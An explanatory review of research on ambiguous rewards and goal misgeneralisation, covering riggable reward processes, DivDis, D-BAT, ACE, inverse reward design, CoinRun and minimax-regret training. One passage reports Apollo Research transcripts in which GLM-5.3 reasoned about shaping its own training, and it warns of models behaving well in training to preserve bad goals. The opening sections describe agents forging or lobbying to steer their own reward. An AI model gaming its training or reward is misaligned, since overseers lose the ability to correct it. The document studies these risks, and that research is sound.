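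Their remedy is to base the reward on something that the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what the envelope contains, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. Designers can avoid this by referring instead to the note that would have been there in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery isn't evidence of what people would otherwise have written. On the grid, agents with this kind of process avoided the mistakes above.

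The remedy requires designers to define much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. Every procedure that consults people late carries this risk, because an agent that expects one answer to be easier to satisfy has a reason to choose the cases, the wording or the person that will produce that answer. It is safer for the designers to choose the questions and finish asking them before the agent starts to optimise.

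Language models learn partly from their own behaviour during training, so a model that understood this could try to steer what it learns. Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, report an early sign of such reasoning in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In transcripts they reviewed, Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. It also weighed what kind of agent it wanted to be in future when deciding what to do. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models. According to Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Misaligned!*, this happened in one or two of every thousand runs.

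In these examples, the model seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them, by behaving well during training so that its goals would not be changed. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, and they urge developers to look for it throughout training. The transcripts come from evaluations, so they are evidence that the model reasons this way, but not that it has ever changed the result of its own training. thezvi was unsurprised, and thought that any model sufficiently aware of its training would do the same.

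### Concepts with several acceptable extensions

Some concepts can legitimately be extended in more than one way. Armstrong's example is temperature, which began as the difference between days that feel hot and days that feel cold. One extension is the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy. Another is the sensation of heat that neuroscientists study. Which one is intended depends on what the concept will be used for.

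"Liberty" is harder because people care about the answer. Persuasion by an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything would leave liberty intact if the word means freedom from force, but would destroy it if the word means being able to form your own views. The two meanings mostly agree in ordinary life, so past uses of the word give little guidance. One group of people might label such cases using the first meaning, and another group using the second.

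Armstrong told AXRP that people's feelings about fairness are strong but depend on the situation, and that a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem fair. Legal equality keeps some of those feelings, sets others aside and permits a lot of inequality. He considers it a successful extrapolation, but doubts that people who started again from the same feelings would arrive at the same concept. He also thinks "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women, although the people who wrote the phrase did not intend that.

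He thinks human rights have been easy to extend largely because the line between humans and other animals is clear. The fiercest arguments concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with different abilities and perhaps different values, the concept would be much harder to apply. People could respond by drawing the boundary more widely or, for beings that don't exist yet, by deciding not to create those that would undermine the principle.

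Societies already have institutions that make such choices. Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts when new situations arise. After heart transplants became possible, "death" generally came to mean brain death, while "clinical death" kept the older sense. A technology that could repair brains would force the definition to change again.

If an AI waited for a parliament to decide, the process would be riggable, because the AI could lobby the members. Under the envelope method, the AI would instead follow the decision the parliament would have made if nobody had switched the AI on. But some of the hardest cases would exist only because of the AI, and a parliament in a world without it might never have considered them.

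## Experiments with image classifiers

A yes-or-no label on an image is a reward with two possible values. Image classifiers therefore let researchers study how an algorithm interprets ambiguous data without training an agent or testing whether it can plan or explore. Researchers can build images in which two features always match, test the algorithm on new images in which they differ, and check its answers against withheld labels. These tests don't cover the danger that an agent will seek out inputs that a faulty candidate scores too highly, because the new images come from a fixed collection.

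Most of the experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards. Researchers have since applied the same idea to reward models for language.

### How DivDis works

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, for "diversify and disambiguate". They explain it with a classifier that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could sort these pictures by animal or by background, but the two rules give different answers for a picture of a cow in the desert.

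DivDis uses one neural network with several output layers, or heads, which share everything else. Each head is a candidate. Training reduces the total

Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head i, the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the designer sets.

L_fit is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the labelled images, so every head has to fit the training data.

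L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled target data, which in this example would include cows in the desert. It measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

Here p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) is how often each pair of predictions occurs, and p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) is how often it would occur if the heads were independent. D_KL measures how far apart the two are. Suppose each head predicts "cow" for half of the pictures. If the heads agree on half of the pictures, the mutual information is zero. If they agree on all of them or disagree on all of them, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, because each prediction then determines the other. Lee and colleagues wanted complete disagreement to count as dependence, since a head that always outputs the opposite of another head still relies on the same features.

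A head that predicted "cow" for every target picture would have no mutual information with any other head, but it would be useless. L_reg discourages this through the term D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ), which penalises a head if its overall proportion of cows and camels differs from an expected proportion p(y). Designers can take p(y) from the labelled data if they expect the new pictures to have a similar balance.

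After training, someone labels the target images on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Most of the experiments used two heads and 16 labels. Sometimes a designer can choose a head without any labeled target images. On images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph, Lee and colleagues used a technique that highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction. For the same training image, one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so a designer who knew that the photograph mattered could pick the right head from that image alone.

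A single network's uncertainty is a poor guide to which images to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a false cue nearly always matches the true one. The classifier is confidently wrong in a large region, so a method that selects uncertain cases for labeling never selects any from that region. Instead, it selects points near the boundary that the classifier already gets right. Disagreement between two heads can reveal such a region even if each is confident.

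### Waterbirds and accidental diversity

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, but Lee and colleagues count 240 exceptions among the 4,795 training images. They removed these exceptions so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They scored each method by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst. Random guessing would score 50%.

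| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of two networks | 34.8% |
| The same ensemble, keeping the better network | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

The networks in an ordinary ensemble differ only by chance, for example because training starts from different random numbers. In this test, labels from the new situation barely helped the ensemble, because neither network relied on the bird enough to be worth choosing. Oliver Daniels had raised the same doubt about ensembles in his reply to Armstrong. In a toy problem with three features that each predicted the label, independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, while the DivDis heads relied on different ones.

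DivDis also had more data than the ensemble, because it trained on unlabelled images from the new situation. But unlabelled data alone probably doesn't explain the result. Lee and colleagues tested how well DivDis and five other methods that use unlabelled images detected tumours in tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. DivDis scored 90.4%, and the best of the others scored 86.7%.

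Having several candidates also reduced the number of labels needed. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, DivDis with 4 labels from the new situation did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain or adjust an ordinary network.

### Weaker results on faces and X-rays

Results on CelebA were more mixed. For each of four pairs of attributes, Lee and colleagues removed every training image in which the two attributes didn't match. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The comparison methods, JTT and Group DRO, give extra weight to exceptions in the training data, but these datasets had none.

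| Label | False cue | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |

For wavy hair, DivDis did worse than ordinary training. One likely reason is that ordinary training already tended to learn the intended feature, so making the heads differ could help little and could lower accuracy.

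On the usual version of CelebA, which keeps the exceptions, DivDis reached 55.0% and JTT 81.1%. To reach that score, JTT had to be tuned on images for which both the label and the false cue were known. When it was tuned for average accuracy instead, it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. Exceptions can't fully explain the gap between the methods, because on the usual version of Waterbirds they were almost level, with DivDis at 85.6% and JTT at 86.7%.

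Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on detecting collapsed lungs, where chest drains mislead classifiers. They measured how often an image with a collapsed lung scored higher than one without. For patients without a drain, this rose from 71.7% with ordinary training to 73.7% with DivDis. The gain is small, and Lee and colleagues gave DivDis some help by selecting the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which is only possible for someone who already suspects that drains mislead the classifier.

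### HappyFaces

In Waterbirds, the bird is clearly the intended feature. Aligned AI, the company Armstrong co-founded, built a dataset called HappyFaces in which either feature could be intended. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD", so a classifier trained on them could be meant to recognise emotions or to read the words. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of face and word, and the task is to produce both classifiers without knowing which combination each image shows.

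Aligned AI scored algorithms on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and caption. Two copies of the caption reader would score 0.75, since they would get every caption and half of the expressions right, so only higher scores indicate success. The task becomes harder as the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict, falls. Aligned AI reported that its own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%. The method averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%, on a scale where a perfect method scores 1. DivDis tended to work best at a mix rate of around 50%.

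One commenter objected that this looked more like a clustering task than a test of how goals extend to new situations. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups by appearance and use the labelled images to recognise two of them, smiling "HAPPY" faces and unsmiling "SAD" ones. It could then produce two classifiers that label the remaining two groups "happy" and "sad" in opposite ways. The commenter didn't expect this method to win the benchmark, but thought that if it did badly, a designer would need more than two classifiers to be ready for every possible split.

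The objection is partly right, because anyone who enters the benchmark knows in advance that there are two features with two values each, which a designer with a truly ambiguous reward doesn't know. Even once the four groups are identified, four classifiers fit the labels: an image could count as happy if the face is happy, if the word is, if both are, or if at least one is. Preferring the first two, which are the intended classifiers, requires a further assumption, such as the expected balance of labels in L_reg. But clustering by appearance is not enough, because photographs of faces also differ in lighting, age and hair, and the labelled images are needed to establish expression and caption as the relevant differences.

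### When each method finds the true rule

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT at about the same time as DivDis. It trains an ordinary network first, and then a second one that fits the same labels but gives different answers on unlabelled images. For each unlabelled image, the second network pays a penalty of

−log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

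where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks' answers differ. If both networks are 99% sure of the same label, the penalty is about 3.9. If they are 99% sure of opposite labels, it is about 0.02. Complete opposition is therefore ideal for D-BAT, whereas DivDis penalises it.

In one experiment, each digit had its own colour during training and a random colour during testing. Ordinary training scored 12.3%, about chance for ten digits, while the better of D-BAT's two networks scored 90.2%. On the pairs of digits and photographs, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%. Gains on more natural data varied. Accuracy in detecting tumours at an unseen hospital rose from 80.3% to 93.1%, but accuracy in recognising everyday objects in the Office-Home dataset rose only from 50.4% to 51.1%.

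The networks are also useful when no one chooses between them. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five categories of images, then tested them on images from other categories. An ordinary ensemble was often more than 90% confident in its answer, while D-BAT's confidence was mostly below 70%. On images from the familiar categories, D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

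Benoit and colleagues used a two-dimensional problem to work out when each method finds the true rule. The inputs are points in a square. The true rule gives label 1 to the right half, and a false rule gives label 1 to the bottom half. The training data contain only the top left quarter, where both rules give 0, and the bottom right quarter, where both give 1. The rules conflict in the other two quarters. The first classifier has learned the false rule, and each method then trains a second classifier, which must be a straight line through the centre. (The version of DivDis here trains one classifier at a time.)

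| Mix rate of unlabelled data | D-BAT's second classifier | DivDis's second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | True rule | Diagonal line |
| 50% | Exact opposite of the false rule | True rule |

At a mix rate of 100%, all the unlabelled points lie in the two disputed quarters. D-BAT disagrees with the false rule on every one of them, which gives the true rule. DivDis is designed to disagree on only half of them, so its line cuts diagonally through the disputed quarters and mislabels half of each. At 50%, the unlabelled points fill the whole square. The true rule disagrees with the false rule on exactly half of them, which is the amount DivDis is designed for. D-BAT is still trained to disagree everywhere, including on points like those in the training data, so it learns a rule that gets every training label wrong.

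Each loss therefore builds in an assumption about how often the true and false rules will conflict. On the pairs of digits and photographs, a wrong assumption lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and neither adjusting the weight on disagreement nor adding more candidates made up for it. The drop was much smaller on CelebA. With hair colour as the label and gender as a perfect false cue, D-BAT's average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8% when the mix rate changed from 100% to 50%, and DivDis's fell from 86.1% to 84.8% when it changed from 50% to 100%. Average accuracy can hide failures in a small group, but these figures suggest that 30 points is closer to a worst case than to a typical drop.

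### The network and the unlabelled images have to match

For Armstrong's images of one digit above another, the features worth separating depended on the unlabelled images, as they do in D-BAT. If D-BAT's first network classifies images by the top digit, an unlabelled image of a zero above a one pushes the second network to classify by the bottom digit.

Benoit and colleagues measured an effect of this kind on photographs. They divided ten categories of objects and animals into two groups of five and took this grouping as the true rule. They then found two false rules, one that a plain network learns readily and one that a convolutional network, a type designed for images, learns readily. The training set contained only photographs on which all three rules agreed. In each of two unlabelled sets, the true rule conflicted with one false rule on every photograph and with the other on half of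 them. D-BAT's accuracy was:

| False rule that always conflicts with the true one | Plain network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| The plain network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The convolutional network's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first network picks up the false rule that is easiest for it to learn, and the second network is trained to disagree with that rule. This leads to the true rule only if the true and false rules conflict on every unlabelled photograph. Otherwise the result is little better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues constructed the data to make the effect as clear as possible, so the experiment is evidence that the best network can depend on the unlabelled images, but it gives little indication of how often this happens by chance.

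The choice of network also mattered on standard datasets. With DivDis, a convolutional network scored 70.5% and a transformer 22.7% on a version of Waterbirds in which the false cue perfectly matched the training labels. On Office-Home, the convolutional network scored 55.9% and the transformer 70.7%. Both had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which network would do best. These large differences fit Benoit and colleagues' theorem that diversity alone guarantees little.

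Adding candidates did not make up for a worse network. Using the second-best network on Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and its performance dropped with 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that a loss averaged over all pairs of heads becomes hard to minimise beyond about eight heads.

Waterbirds was built around two features, though, so a third head may have had no other useful feature to learn. Lee and colleagues tested a task with four features. Each image combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph, and each of these predicted the label perfectly. The table gives the best accuracy any head reached on each feature. The last row gives, for comparison, the accuracy of networks trained on correct labels for that feature.

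| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Correct labels | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every feature, so Benoit and colleagues' finding probably doesn't hold for data with many readings. But even with four heads, DivDis barely found the photograph feature, so if that had been the intended feature, no amount of labelling would have led to a good choice among the heads.

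### A method with an adjustable guess

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues confirmed that DivDis and D-BAT depend on the mix rate. They tested both on six image and text datasets with a perfect false cue, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. DivDis again did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values. D-BAT's typical accuracy was low at every rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to datasets on which neither feature is much simpler than the other. They say the first network then learns a blend of the two, so the second has no clear feature to disagree with.

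DivDis has trouble at low mix rates because its loss penalises the correct pair of classifiers. If the two correct classifiers disagree on only 10% of images and both labels are equally common, their mutual information is about 0.37. Training can lower the mutual information by making the learned classifiers disagree on images where the correct ones agree.

Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, requires less disagreement. At each step it finds the unlabelled images on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only those images. The designer sets a minimum mix rate, which determines how many images to use, and the rate used in training rises gradually from zero toward that minimum. As long as the true mix rate is at least as high as the minimum, the correct pair of classifiers has the lowest possible loss.

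With the minimum set to 10%, ACE did better than every other method at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With the minimum set to 50%, it was the best method at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates. ACE therefore still depends on a guess about how often the candidates conflict, but the designer can see and change that guess. Daniels and colleagues also propose ways to estimate the mix rate without labels from the new situations. Their comparison used test labels to match each head to a feature, so it measures how well the methods find the candidates, not how well anyone could choose between them.

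### Without images from the new situations

All these results depend on unlabelled examples, and a designer who wants to extend a reward to future situations may not have any. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with substitutes. For the task of telling cars from trucks, they used unlabelled images that paired digits with frogs, cats and other things. D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. On a similar task with coats and dresses, it fell only from 94.8% to 89.0%. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT to work without a separate unlabelled set.

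A badly chosen substitute can also make the method fail. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails to produce useful variety if telling the unlabelled images from the training images is easier than learning a new feature. The second network can then use the same feature as the first on the training images and give the opposite answer on the unlabelled ones.

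## Experiments with agents in simulated environments

Unlike an image classifier, an agent that has learned the wrong candidate can use all its other skills to pursue it.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it using a set of training environments E and a set of new environments E′. Let R be the intended reward, π the agent's policy, and π^R a policy that maximises R. The agent misgeneralises if there is another reward R′ such that

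in E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

in E′: π ≈ π^R′ ≉ π^R

The agent's behaviour in training is consistent with maximising either reward, but in the new environments it is consistent only with maximising R′. The corridor agent that walks away from the coin is an example.

An agent that bumps into walls also earns little reward, but it isn't pursuing anything. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two cases by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ:

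p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Two probabilities of the agent's path are compared, one assuming that the agent is pursuing some goal R and the other that it is following some fixed rule d, which need not serve any goal. The prior probability of each goal or rule is η. Low reward counts as goal misgeneralisation if the path is more probable under the assumption that the agent is pursuing a goal.

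In one experiment, researchers calculated the probability that policies trained in a small grid world were goal-directed. One policy still walked to the old goal location when the goal was moved after training, and its probability was 99.99%. Another got stuck when its starting point was moved, and its probability was 6.7%. The sums in this calculation are too large to compute in complex environments, so experiments there usually rely on observing the agent's behavior.

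*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that ambiguous training can never rule out this failure. Suppose two goals require the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. If training can produce any capable agent that does well on the training environments, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, which depends on the algorithm's inductive bias.

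### What agents learn from CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. Software generates each level with its own layout of obstacles. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin at the far right. The level ends when the character collects the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

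Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

In training the coin also lay next to a wall, so "reach the wall" is another wrong goal that fits, besides "go right". The agents had two parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The actor kept going right in all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. That estimate did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. A single agent had therefore learned two wrong candidates, "go right" in the actor and "reach the wall" in the critic.

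It is then unclear where a method based on coverage would find the intended reward. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain. This helped, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better.

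To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers to decide when to call the expert, using levels where the coin had been moved. The helper that saw the screen called the expert in 11.4% of steps when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other saw only the agent's internal features and called the expert less often with a coin visible (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). They conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. If so, no reward model built on those features could specifically reward getting the coin, however many candidates a designer trained.

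### Averaging two candidates or choosing one

In 2023, Armstrong and his colleagues reported an agent that formed both of the CoinRun rewards he had asked for in 2021. They called the method ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation").

The ordinary agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The ACE agent also began on levels like these. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. It headed mostly right and saved the images from its first 50 steps. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidates, one that matched reaching the right-hand end and another that matched getting the coin.

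Armstrong and colleagues then used the candidates in two ways. One agent, which they called "prudent", maximised the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly, and picked the one with the coin. That agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The baseline was a simple program that moved or jumped right at random. Tests on 50,000 new levels gave these results:

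| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Move-right baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The averaging agent's gain over the baseline was 2.7 times the standard agent's, and the gain after a person chose between the candidates was 4.5 times the standard agent's. Averaging the two candidates added 6.29 points to the standard agent's score, and choosing between them added another 6.28. In this experiment, averaging achieved about 60% of the gain over the baseline that a person's choice achieved.

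Averaging may look better in CoinRun than it would elsewhere. Each candidate gives its reward only once per level, an extreme form of diminishing returns, so an agent that has reached the right-hand end has a reason to go back for the coin. In the corridor, where an agent earns reward for every step it spends on either of the two squares, an averaging agent would stay on the nearer one. Averaging also has a drawback in CoinRun if collecting the coin ends the level, as in the original game. The agent then has to visit the right-hand end first to earn both rewards, which gives it more chances to die on the way.

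Armstrong and colleagues say their method uses no new reward information. This is true of the averaging agent, but the person's choice is information about the reward, even though it is only one yes-or-no answer. One answer was enough because only two candidates were left and a picture could show the difference between them. "Go to the wall" didn't need to be a third candidate because the wall was still at the right-hand end in the new levels.

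The comparison with the standard agent isn't quite fair, since that agent had no practice on the new levels. The extra practice was only one two-thousandth of the original training, though, so it probably explains little of the gain. More importantly, Armstrong and colleagues didn't test an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear whether the best ACE agent missed the coin in 28.30% of levels because of a flawed learned reward or a lack of playing skill. They also report no repeated training runs.

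The algorithm was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't check how it produced exactly two candidates. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that a patent was pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many new levels. Daniels and colleagues published a classification method with the same name in 2025, but the CoinRun paper gives too little detail to tell whether the two methods used the same loss.

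### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that a designer has written by hand, rather than from examples of rewarded situations, as ACE did. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat this reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The designer checked that the reward worked in the environments they had in mind, but it may give no information about what they want in others.

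They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w a candidate for the intended weights. The probability of the candidate is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average count of each feature when a robot follows the written reward in training, so w·φ̃ is the score the candidate gives that behaviour. The number β is higher for a more skilful designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so scoring all behaviour highly does not make a candidate more likely.

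Now suppose the training environment contains no lava. The lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), so the lava weight affects neither. Seeing the written reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about that weight, even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero.

The robot then plans for the worst case among candidates sampled from this distribution. Suppose it can reach its target by crossing one lava square or by taking a detour that loses 0.4 points, and the sampled lava weights are −5, 0 and 5. The robot takes the detour because crossing could lose 5 points, whereas a robot that planned for the average weight of 0 would cross the lava.

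Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot received 50 sensor readings for each square but no direct indicator of lava. The designer intended scores of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of these terrains. The fitted reward's score for lava was arbitrary, and a robot that took this reward literally often drove into lava. The cautious robot largely avoided it. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to name the terrain and assigned the scores to its outputs, since the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target.

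In another version, two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about lava, which registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The written reward used only one sensor. The cautious robot couldn't tell which sensor mattered, so it went to a target that both identified.

The worst-case rule worked much better when it took the worst candidate separately for each step than when it took the worst candidate for a whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because they sampled a limited number of candidates. The whole-path rule needs one sampled candidate that gives low reward to every kind of terrain at once, while the step-by-step rule can use a different candidate for each. The results also depended on the zero point of the rewards, and setting it at the average feature counts from training worked best.

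The robot is cautious about anything new, so it would avoid the unfamiliar square even if it held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer further questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added such questions to the method. The designer compares possible rewards, and the answers narrow the distribution, so the candidates are used to select a reward as well as to keep the robot cautious.

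The method has been difficult to scale up. At least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which supported the original research, tried and had trouble getting it to work. Estimating the distribution requires solving a planning problem for each reward the designer might have written, which is slow in all but small environments. The weighted sums are also restrictive. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match the intended reward, so the set of candidates would not contain it.

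*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) made the designer's task easier by asking for a separate reward in each environment and inferring one common reward. It tested this with people who designed rewards for a grid world and for a robot arm with seven joints. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined questions with cautious planning and processed new environments in batches, so that the robot could learn about features absent from earlier ones. This method found the true reward more efficiently than its predecessors, but the environments were only grids of 12 by 12 squares.

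### Training on levels where the candidates disagree

If a designer can score new situations correctly, it is simpler to include some of them in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. Mazes required more variety, because an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner still used the corner as a guide until the area where cheese could appear was quite large.

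*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best score, it can produce this agent.

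Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score in a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected total reward. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret while the agent learns to reduce that regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose exclusively levels where this matters, which raises the loss from 0.01 to as much as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent is within ε of the best score on every mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so that a perfect policy would have no regret on any level.

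The experiments tested the idea in three kinds of maze, varying the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from the wrong one. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when the share was 1%, and some did at lower shares. The strongest method edited levels and used a solver to calculate the exact regret. It remained robust in all three mazes at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001%.

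Most real tasks have no solver available, so regret usually has to be estimated, for example as the best score so far minus the current score. With that estimate, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training in one of the mazes, where the agent collects keys to open chests and the wrong goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Agents seldom achieve a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimate misses much of the regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, have since developed a better estimate that identifies more of the difficult levels. Combined with their new way of generating levels, it consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. The researchers were trying to improve performance in general, not specifically to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

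Minimax-regret training also requires an adversary that can find or create levels that distinguish the goals. When no training level did, an adversary that only replayed levels couldn't help, but one that edited levels could, as long as its edits could separate the cheese from the corner.

The method's most important assumption for an ambiguous objective is that the reward is correct in every level. If a designer mistakenly wrote R_end for the corridor, an agent that walked past the coin to square 5 would have no regret, and the adversary would find nothing to correct. The method therefore helps agents learn a reward that the designer already has, but it doesn't choose between candidate rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in the rare levels. A designer could use a set of candidate rewards to find which of those levels a person needs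 to score.

### Which goal wins when training is ambiguous

A designer who could predict which candidate ordinary training would produce could more easily decide when to look for others. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

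Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, and shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Both experiments used neural networks that learned from images of mazes, yet their results differed, so a designer can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

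The agents' choices were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the logistic formula from reward modelling to turn scores into choices. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the goal objects in the two stages shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

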